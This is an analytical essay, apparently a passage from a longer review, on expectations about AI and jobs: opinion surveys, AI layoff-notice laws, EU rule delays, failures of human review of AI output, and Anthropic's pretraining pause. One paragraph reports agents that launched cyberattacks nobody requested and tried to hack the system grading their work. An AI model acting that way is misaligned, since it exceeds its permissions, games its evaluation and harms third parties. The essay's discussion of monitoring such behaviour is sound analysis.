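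Telling people when experts expect AI to threaten jobs seems to make little difference to the policies they support. In a March 2024 study of 2,440 US adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that experts expected this by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that support for retraining programmes and a basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. They might take an early date more seriously now that AI is much more capable.

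In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political statements on 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic politician expected new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

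| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant effect |

The first column fits the theory. But the pessimistic statement contained a promise of protection as well as a forecast, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them changed people's minds. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, so drawing attention to the subject may have some effect, whatever people expect.

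When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining differences in policy preferences. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but could easily have missed one half that size. People also hear about AI and jobs repeatedly, so reading one statement once may be a poor imitation of years of news coverage.

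Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific information about automation and jobs, which reduced their fears. The information changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on their earlier beliefs about the future of work. Correcting an exaggerated forecast in a newspaper therefore won't necessarily make all its readers want less regulation.

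### What the public thought in 2026

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reported that 68% of 1,000 adults surveyed in May agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses for American workers within ten years.

These polls don't show that news coverage made people uneasy, because people who already distrust technology may pay more attention to alarming stories about it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. The best predictor of whether people thought AI was good for humanity was their optimism about science and technology in general, an attitude many probably held before they heard of ChatGPT.

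People don't seem to want regulation mainly to protect their own jobs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI didn't differ by occupation. It suggests that concern about job loss is widely shared. Many people may instead want regulation for other reasons, such as privacy or safety, which would also make their occupation less important.

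### From opinion to the political agenda

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues found that the public wanted intervention, but political parties said little about AI in their programmes or on social media. They argue that parties had little to gain from the subject, because political statements about it moved people toward moderate positions and made them less willing to sign petitions. That conclusion is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign. They also cite research finding that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation rather than offshoring.

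By 2026 the US Congress was paying more attention to AI's effects on jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026. They mainly aimed to collect better data and support training. None of the bills came close to the taxes and basic income that Golin and Rauh asked about.

The best-known of these bills is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. Hawley justified it by saying that experts project unemployment of 10–20% within five years (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). This resembles a forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted that AI could push unemployment to 20%, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a SIEPR brief by Stanford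 economists. The brief also says he predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, but he had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

A forecast by the head of an AI company thus appears to have reached the Senate as the view of unnamed experts. But it didn't lead the two senators to agree on how to support the unemployed. Sara Jacobs, who co-sponsored the House version, said AI would rapidly transform the economy but "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent". Politicians who share that uncertainty can agree to count job losses even if they would disagree about raising taxes.

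### Laws on reporting AI layoffs

Federal and state laws known as WARN acts require US employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. Three states have added AI to these notices.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In use since March 2025 | Employers answer whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and name the technology if it did |
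| Connecticut | In force since October 2026 | Notices address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change |
| California | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 | Notices give extra information if AI or automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses |
| Federal | Bills before the Senate and House | Large companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor |

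New York added a question about AI to its layoff notices on the instruction of Governor Kathy Hochul, who wanted data on how technology affects workers, Clark and Foreman report in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. In the first year or so, more than 160 companies filed notices and none reported an AI-related layoff, according to the National Law Review. If each company had a 5% chance of having AI-related layoffs and all answered accurately, the chance that none would report any was about 0.95^160, or 0.03%. Either such layoffs were rarer than that or some companies didn't report them.

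Employers have different incentives when filling in a government form than when talking to investors. Nationally, they blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in 2025. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

Even accurate layoff notices would miss much of the job loss that executives expect from AI. The UK firms that Yotzov and colleagues asked expected to make most of their cuts by hiring less, which layoff notices don't cover. According to Foley's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026), the Senate bill would make employers report vacancies they left unfilled because of AI, along with the workers they laid off, hired or retrained because of it.

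Layoffs made in anticipation of AI are another difficulty. California's law applies when AI displaces workers "by replacing or automating jobs", in the words of Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres hasn't automated their jobs, and one that expects AI to do the work next year might argue that it hasn't automated the jobs yet. Both may be able to leave AI out of their notices even though expectations about AI caused the cuts.

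### The EU's postponement

In 2026, EU legislators delayed rules on AI at work. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, classes systems for hiring and managing workers as high-risk. Companies that make or use these systems were due to take on new duties, such as risk management and record-keeping, in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed these duties until December 2027.

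The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. It presented the wider package of changes as a way to cut costs and make European businesses more competitive. While the missing standards were a practical problem, the argument about competitiveness relied on an expectation about what companies would achieve with fewer rules.

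The postponed duties deal mainly with harm from AI that makes or influences decisions about people, such as discrimination in hiring. They wouldn't have prevented an employer from replacing its staff with software, so legislators could postpone them without taking a view on how many jobs AI will eliminate. The postponement therefore doesn't show that Europeans had stopped worrying about jobs.

### Unions, business and actual events

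Organised interests explain the content of California's laws better than public opinion does. Legislators responding only to widespread fear of job loss would probably have protected workers in general from being replaced. The new laws limit automated dismissal decisions and some workplace surveillance for workers in general, but most workers replaced by AI are entitled only to better information in layoff notices. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the new layoff-notice law does not change the 60-day notice period, the penalties or the thresholds that determine which layoffs it covers.

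Some unionised occupations got much more protection. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists laws that prohibit the state university system from replacing its faculty with AI, require public school employees to be human, and make businesses provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A union representing the affected workers sponsored each law. These laws could make forecasts of job loss partly self-defeating, because they preserve some jobs even if AI becomes able to do them.

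Union support wasn't always enough for a bill to become law. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated dismissals, and in 2026 he signed a revised version. Public expectations may have changed between the two decisions, but the bill had also changed. Business groups had influence too, although they lost in this case. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed this bill and the one on layoff notices because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Liz Shuler, the president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, said opponents had spent millions of dollars to defeat the package, though she has an interest in making the victory sound hard-won.

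Legislators may also have been reacting to events. They had seen companies announce layoffs and blame AI, and recent graduates struggle to find work. But AI had not caused mass unemployment. SIEPR calculates that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Expectations are a better explanation in New York than in California, because Hochul ordered New York's question in January 2025, well before the surge in layoff announcements blaming AI in 2026, while Newsom signed California's bill after months of such announcements.

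The EU's amendment is a clearer case of legislators responding to harm that had already occurred. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but it also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people and gave companies only until December 2026 to comply. Victims of these apps could show legislators the harm, while people who expect to lose a job to AI in 2030 have only a forecast and need a union or a sympathetic senator to turn it into a bill.

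## Safety practice: relying on human review

People who would leave AI to existing workplace rules can defend that view with a simple safety argument:

1. AI does only routine work.
2. A qualified person checks the work before anyone relies on it.
3. The procedures for checking people's work are good enough for AI's.
4. So little new protection is needed.

The 2023 workshop participants mostly trusted checks such as code review without asking how well they work. How many errors get through depends on four things:

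errors missed = N × e × (1 − r × d)

where N is the number of pieces of work, e the share with a serious error, r the share that a person reviews, and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an office produces 1,000 documents a month, 5% have errors, people review 90% of them and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. About 14 errors get through. If AI doubles the output and the busier staff review only 70% and catch 60%, the number rises to 58. To get back to 14, AI would have to cut the error rate from 5% to about 1.2%. That isn't out of the question, so review can get worse while the work as a whole stays just as safe.

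### Invented cases in court filings

Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents. In June 2023, weeks before the law workshop, a federal court in New York ruled on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had filed case law made up by ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public record of such rulings. It contained 1,545 cases worldwide on June 4, 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

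Most US court decisions involving lawyers and AI hallucinations are recent. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 in Charlotin's data for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October. Courts have fined, suspended and reprimanded lawyers, and removed some from their cases. Vaquill found a lawyer listed as the responsible party in only 587 of the 1,492 US entries in the database by early October 2026. In many of the others, such as those where people represented themselves, there may have been no qualified reviewer.

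We can't work out from these counts how often review fails, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Judges may also be looking harder for invented cases than they did in 2024, and the database leaves out any that nobody noticed. But it records hundreds of lawyers who failed to make a check that takes minutes, on documents for which they were personally responsible. One likely reason is that lawyers are used to reading paralegals' drafts for weak arguments and have rarely needed to ask whether the cases exist.

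Opponents and judges also read filings, so existing procedures did eventually catch these errors, but courts have still decided that they need more safeguards. Pfefferkorn's *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* notes that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist. It also cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, which lawyers might reasonably have trusted more than a chatbot.

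### A software company that doubled its output

In software, AI no longer does only routine work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and new features and bug fixes had grown faster than maintenance.

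| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. These figures imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 9). Reviewers commented in writing on about two-thirds more changes than before (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.7), but they couldn't keep up with the volume.

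Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the human review had added little, or the AI reviewers were good substitutes for people.

He and colleagues are more cautious, because these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. A company also reverses a bad change only after somebody notices it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones introduced by AI. The results are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

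Even a recorded human review may now depend on AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. AI can help reviewers get through more code, but those who rely on an AI summary may miss what it leaves out.

Human review of code is least common where agents do the most work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors were already getting less review before they had agents, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

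### Following a machine's bad advice

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It lowers d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Most of the good experiments are in medicine, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews them.

In one study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists thought came from a new AI system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

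AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at scans containing cancers that the AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

These effects are probably larger than in real clinics, because the researchers included far more errors than a working system makes and no patient was at risk. Wrong advice also reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A law firm that replaces an error-prone junior lawyer with an equally error-prone chatbot may therefore be no worse off per document, although the chatbot can write many more documents.

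### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Reviewers can also get worse at their job when they do less of it unaided. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the change: −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points).

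The study was not randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and their performance after it was removed was not significantly different from their starting level.

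The two results can be reconciled. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade when the AI is removed. The Norwegian trial also wasn't precise enough to rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio goes down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Workplaces that adopt AI usually keep it, so the Polish conditions are closer to those of an ordinary office.

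### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

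The law thus assumes that reviewers are skilled, have enough time, and will resist automation bias once they know about it. Sánchez describes a trial that casts doubt on the last assumption. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

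Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight isn't effective if a recruiter has ten seconds for each rejected applicant, but the article leaves that to be settled case by case. Most of the work discussed in the 2023 workshops, such as writing advertisements or code, generally isn't high-risk under the Act, so employers can decide how much checking it needs.

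### When checking works

In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload also fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps with such tasks because a doctor can easily check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a whole diagnosis is harder because it takes much the same reasoning as making one.

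A trial with 50 doctors fits this idea. Access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores on difficult written cases (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The doctors presumably couldn't tell when to accept its advice. Reviewers can therefore make the result worse by rejecting good work, a possibility missing from the argument for human review.

Some failures are invisible to anyone who checks one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees a few alerts a week can't work out these error rates. Somebody has to collect the model's results and compare them with what happened to the patients.

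Accountability matters because it gives reviewers a reason to check. If checking costs a reviewer c, an error is present with probability p, and missing it costs the reviewer L, then checking is worthwhile for that person only if

p × L > c

Suppose a check takes $10 of a lawyer's time and a missed error costs the lawyer $1,000. Checking saves the lawyer money as long as more than 1% of documents contain an error. If better AI cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the lawyer has a reason to stop checking. But the client, who might lose $50,000 from an error, would want checks to continue until the rate fell to 0.02%. So improvements in AI can weaken human review unless the reviewer bears more of the client's loss.

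Relying on human review assumes that someone can check the work before it has any effect, which often isn't true of agents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack into the system grading their work. Reviewing the agents' final answer would have come too late to stop them. Protecting against such behaviour requires limiting what agents can access and monitoring them while they work, neither of which a lawyer or journalist would recognise as an existing review procedure.

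### Anthropic's training delay

Developers who expect rapid and dangerous progress have a reason to act before anything goes badly wrong. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

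That is true only of the delay itself. In September, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down. One was the OpenAI incident, and he said that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. The other was that AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic was therefore responding partly to events and partly to what it expected more capable agents to do.

The delay probably won't slow AI much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland expects this to do more, delaying the full automation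 of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept doing it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they use the AI Futures Project's model, so this isn't independent support.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, but Anthropic's main stated purpose was to make its next model safer. Six weeks of security work could be well worth it even if progress slowed by only two days. Outsiders can't yet judge whether the company uses the time well. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

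### Care and haste together

Anthropic's expectations have led it to act both cautiously and hastily. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had recently found the company improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate of two is right, stopping all work for six weeks would still leave a year's progress at about 1.8 times the old rate (2 × 46 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.8).

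The two responses come from different parts of the same expectation, that advanced AI is dangerous and that others will build it anyway. The first part implies that a developer should slow down, but the second implies that stopping alone may just let someone less careful take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly for this reason and argues that a leading company can pull its competitors toward safer practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that competitors then copy the race to superintelligence along with the safety practices, which is a bad trade if those practices are inadequate.

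Expectations also led to haste at the software company that doubled its output. Its managers expected AI to allow large gains and set a target for code, but the target didn't measure how much of the code people had reviewed.

Delaying a model to back up a warning should put a developer at a disadvantage, since US developers are, as Amodei says, rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may value a reputation for safety. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of care than the original announcement, because Anthropic would be giving up more of its lead.

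## Where the assumption of a collective expectation fails

Newspapers and consultancies often predict that AI will disrupt work on a large scale, while most workers in the 2023 workshops expected a tool for menial tasks. Someone who notices this gap may think it will affect how quickly AI spreads. The reasoning is roughly:

1. People share an expectation of what AI will do to work.
2. Media coverage shows what that expectation is.
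3. People act on it even if they privately doubt it.
4. So a gap between the media and workers will change how much firms and their staff adopt and use AI.

### Four meanings of "collective"

A shared or collective expectation could mean any of four things. A majority belief is one that most people hold. A belief thought to be common is one that people attribute to most others, rightly or wrongly. A public script is what people say in meetings, strategy documents and newspapers, whatever they privately think. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

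Suppose an insurer has 100 staff, and its chief executive says AI will handle most claims within two years. Twenty believe this and 80 doubt it. Nobody voices doubt, so each person thinks about 70 colleagues believe it, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Each doubter will go along with the plan, by attending the training and praising it in meetings, if they expect at least half their colleagues to do the same. They do expect that, so all 100 go along. The forecast is a public script that staff think most of their colleagues believe, although most of them doubt it.

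Suppose the insurer runs an anonymous poll and emails the result to each person separately, so that each thinks nobody else has seen it. Everyone then knows that 80 people doubt the claim. But each doubter thinks the others still believe the claim is popular and will go along with it, so all 100 may carry on as before. If the chief executive instead reads out the result at a staff meeting, it becomes common knowledge, and each doubter has a reason to expect the others to stop going along. Support could fall from 100 to 20 without anyone changing their mind about AI. Support could also hold if the doubters expect each other to keep trying to please the chief executive.

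The argument about the media and workers conflates several of these meanings. Newspapers can show a public script, and people can go along with a claim they doubt because they think others accept it. The 2023 workshops, however, recorded what workers said they themselves believed.

The assumption of a collective expectation also doesn't support the conclusion that gaps between media forecasts and workers' expectations shape adoption. If everyone acted on the shared expectation regardless of private doubts, workers' private views would make no difference, and neither would the gap. The gap can matter only if some people act on the shared expectation while others act on their own. For example, managers might buy AI because of what they read, while staff use it only where they find it helpful.

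### Competing futures in the Belgian press

In *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers examined 485 articles about the future of work published in Belgian newspapers and magazines from 2015 to 2021. They also surveyed 570 people from five groups: technology experts, writers and journalists, economists and labour-market experts, policy makers and officials, and engaged citizens.

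The study found seven competing narratives in the press. The two most common were bleak, one about the growing power of data and the other about social collapse, and the articles presented both as likely. But all five groups in the survey rated two hopeful narratives highest, one in which workers retrain and one in which AI assists them.

The groups differed significantly in how strongly they believed five of the seven narratives. Dries and colleagues report an F statistic for each narrative, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. With five groups and 570 people, the share of all variation in belief that lies between the groups is

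share = 4F ÷ (4F + 565)

| Narrative | Strongest believers | F | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers retrain | Economists and labour-market experts | 12.08 | 7.9% |
| AI assists workers | Technology experts | 8.36 | 5.6% |
| AI destroys jobs | Writers and journalists | 4.22 | 2.9% |
| Society collapses | Writers and journalists | 2.98 | 2.1% |
| People work less | Technology experts | 2.66 | 1.8% |

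A person's professional group is a weak guide to what they expect. Even for retraining, over 90% of the variation was between people in the same group. Careless or inconsistent answers also count as variation within groups, so the group's true influence is probably somewhat larger. The groups ranked the narratives in much the same order, so respondents shared a rough ranking of possible futures but disagreed about how likely each one was.

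The narrative of mass job destruction ranked sixth of the seven in the press, and respondents gave it one of the lowest ratings. Yet Dries and colleagues concluded that it was central to the debate, because speakers mostly defined their own position by accepting or rejecting it. They repeatedly cited Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast, usually shortened to the headline claim that 47% of jobs were at high risk. A director of the Flemish employment service, for example, said such studies had confused tasks with jobs, then recommended new skills.

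This is good evidence for the theory, because experts who thought the job-loss forecast was wrong still had to respond to it. But it also shows that we may learn little about anyone's beliefs from a collective expectation. A researcher who assumed that Belgians believed the most contested forecast in the newspapers would have been badly mistaken.

The study provides less evidence about employees because none of the five groups consisted of ordinary workers. Factory workers and trade unionists appeared in the articles, but Dries and colleagues put them in a miscellaneous category that supplied the main speaker in only 6% of articles. The economists who recommended retraining had the lowest risk of automation of anyone in the survey. All the articles also date from before ChatGPT, when few office workers had reason to think about AI.

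### Opposed views at the same firm

*Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) does include workers, through Glassdoor reviews by US employees. The full set has over 12 million reviews, more than 4 million of them from 2021 onward. Keum and Wang used job titles and other career information to sort the reviewers into seven levels of seniority, from entry-level staff to senior executives. They compared people at different levels in the same firm, year and occupation, such as a partner and a junior associate at one law firm.

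Senior employees mentioned AI more often and more favourably. They connected it with strategy and productivity, while junior employees connected it with their skills, careers and relationships at work. Some reviewers are more negative in general, so Keum and Wang also compared the sentences about AI with the rest of the same review. Seniority explained at least as much of the variation in how often employees mentioned AI as their occupation's exposure to AI did.

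Keum and Wang's three reasons are that senior people decide how their firm uses AI, that their own tasks are harder to automate, and that they keep more of the gains. A law partner, for example, benefits from lower costs if AI does junior lawyers' research, or from the extra work they get done if it makes them faster.

Differences like these can disappear in an average. Suppose a firm has 20 senior employees who rate AI at +4 and 80 junior employees who rate it at −1. The average is (20 × 4 − 80 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0, which looks like indifference even though every employee rates AI above or below zero. Keum and Wang suggest that something similar could explain why two earlier studies of Glassdoor reviews disagreed about whether AI makes employees more or less satisfied.

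But people with opposed feelings about AI may still have the same expectations. The partner and the associate may both expect AI to do most legal research by 2028, and that may be why one is pleased and the other frightened. Keum and Wang measured what people mentioned and how they felt, not what they predicted. Their results are strong evidence that employees' attitudes to AI differ, but weaker evidence that their forecasts do. Keum and Wang make no causal claims, and people who choose to write reviews may not be typical employees.

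Adoption may depend on how workers feel about what they expect AI to do. An associate who expects AI research tools to work perfectly, but dislikes that prospect, has little reason to help the firm introduce them. A colleague may share that expectation and welcome it. A survey that asked the two lawyers only what AI will be able to do would find no gap between them and miss the conflict.

### What workers learn from headlines and from use

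Media coverage is most likely to reflect workers' expectations when workers have no experience of the technology themselves. Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2025), a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found that three in four employees thought AI agents would be vital for future success. Only 13% said their workplace had built agents into its processes, and only a third understood how agents work. Many employees must therefore have formed their views from what other people said about agents.

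People who use AI have evidence besides media forecasts. BCG reported that employees fear agents less as they get to know them, while Hartley and colleagues found more fear of job loss among people who used AI for more hours. Whichever pattern is more common, a worker who has spent months with a tool may hold views that no one could have predicted from newspaper coverage.

The timing of the Glassdoor reviews also suggests that workers weren't just repeating the news. News coverage of AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but mentions of AI in the reviews accelerated sharply only in 2025 and 2026, when they reached about nine times their 2021 level. Keum and Wang attribute the delay to the time it takes for AI to reach people's daily work. However, many employers announced layoffs in those years and blamed AI, so some reviewers may have been reacting to news of the layoffs.

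Newspaper forecasts and workers' expectations may also concern different periods. In the Belgian study, just over half of the articles placed the future of work in the distant future. About a fifth gave a specific year, on average about 34 years ahead, although a few extremely distant dates raised that average. A prediction about the 2050s is of little use to an accountant deciding whether to let AI reconcile this month's accounts.

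*What Employees Expect from AI*, by Edh, Hedenmo and colleagues, reports on 15 focus groups with about 60 office workers at three Swedish companies that were adopting AI. The companies were a lighting manufacturer, a component supplier and a technology consultancy. Employees talked mostly about their own jobs and about changes outside the company, and they wanted to move from experimenting with AI to having routines and rules. Some saw a dilemma whether or not AI delivered what was promised. An employee can worry that a tool will fail and also about what will happen to their job if it succeeds.

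Edh and colleagues think such expectations come from personal experience, public discussion and stories about other organisations, but their study can't separate these influences. Company representatives trained by the researchers ran 12 of the 15 sessions, so participants may sometimes have said what they thought was acceptable at their company instead of what they expected.

### What executives think employees feel

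The insurer example relied on people misjudging what others think, and there is evidence that executives often do. In *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025) report that 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of individual contributors (employees who don't manage others) agreed.

Employees who "agreed" could have meant that they were enthusiastic themselves or that they thought their colleagues were. BCG ran the survey, and its summary of the article supports the first reading, because it describes leaders as overestimating employees' enthusiasm more than twofold (76 ÷ 31 ≈ 2.5). Executives also believed employees had more influence than employees themselves did. According to Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team’s attitude for AI*, 80% of executives thought employees' views shaped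 decisions about AI, compared with 27% of individual contributors.

Executives who make this mistake might buy AI without budgeting for training or asking staff what they need. They would then be acting on a supposedly collective expectation that is mostly their own. The survey doesn't show whether any did this, because it compared opinions, not decisions.

It provides even less support for the claim that people act on an expectation they privately doubt. The executives may sincerely believe in AI and misjudge their staff. The employees may doubt AI and not use it, or use it only because their manager told them to, which requires no belief about what colleagues think. Enthusiasm also differs from expectation, as it did for the partner and the associate.

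Experiments in which researchers tell people what others are doing come closer to a test. European firms planned to invest more in AI after learning that more of their competitors were doing so than they had thought. But they may have taken this as evidence that AI works, in which case they stopped doubting it rather than acting despite their doubts.

Researchers could test this by asking employees what they expect AI to do in their job, what they think most of their colleagues expect, and how much they use it. If people who doubt AI use it more when they think their colleagues believe in it, the claim about private doubt has some support. The researchers would then have to check that these people weren't using it more because their office had better software.

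### How the theory accommodates disagreement

Sociologists of expectations have long known that people disagree about the future. In 2006 Kornelia Konrad distinguished collective expectations from particular actors' expectations about their own projects. For example, "AI will transform insurance" would be a collective expectation, while "agents will settle our windscreen claims by June" would be one company's expectation about its own project.

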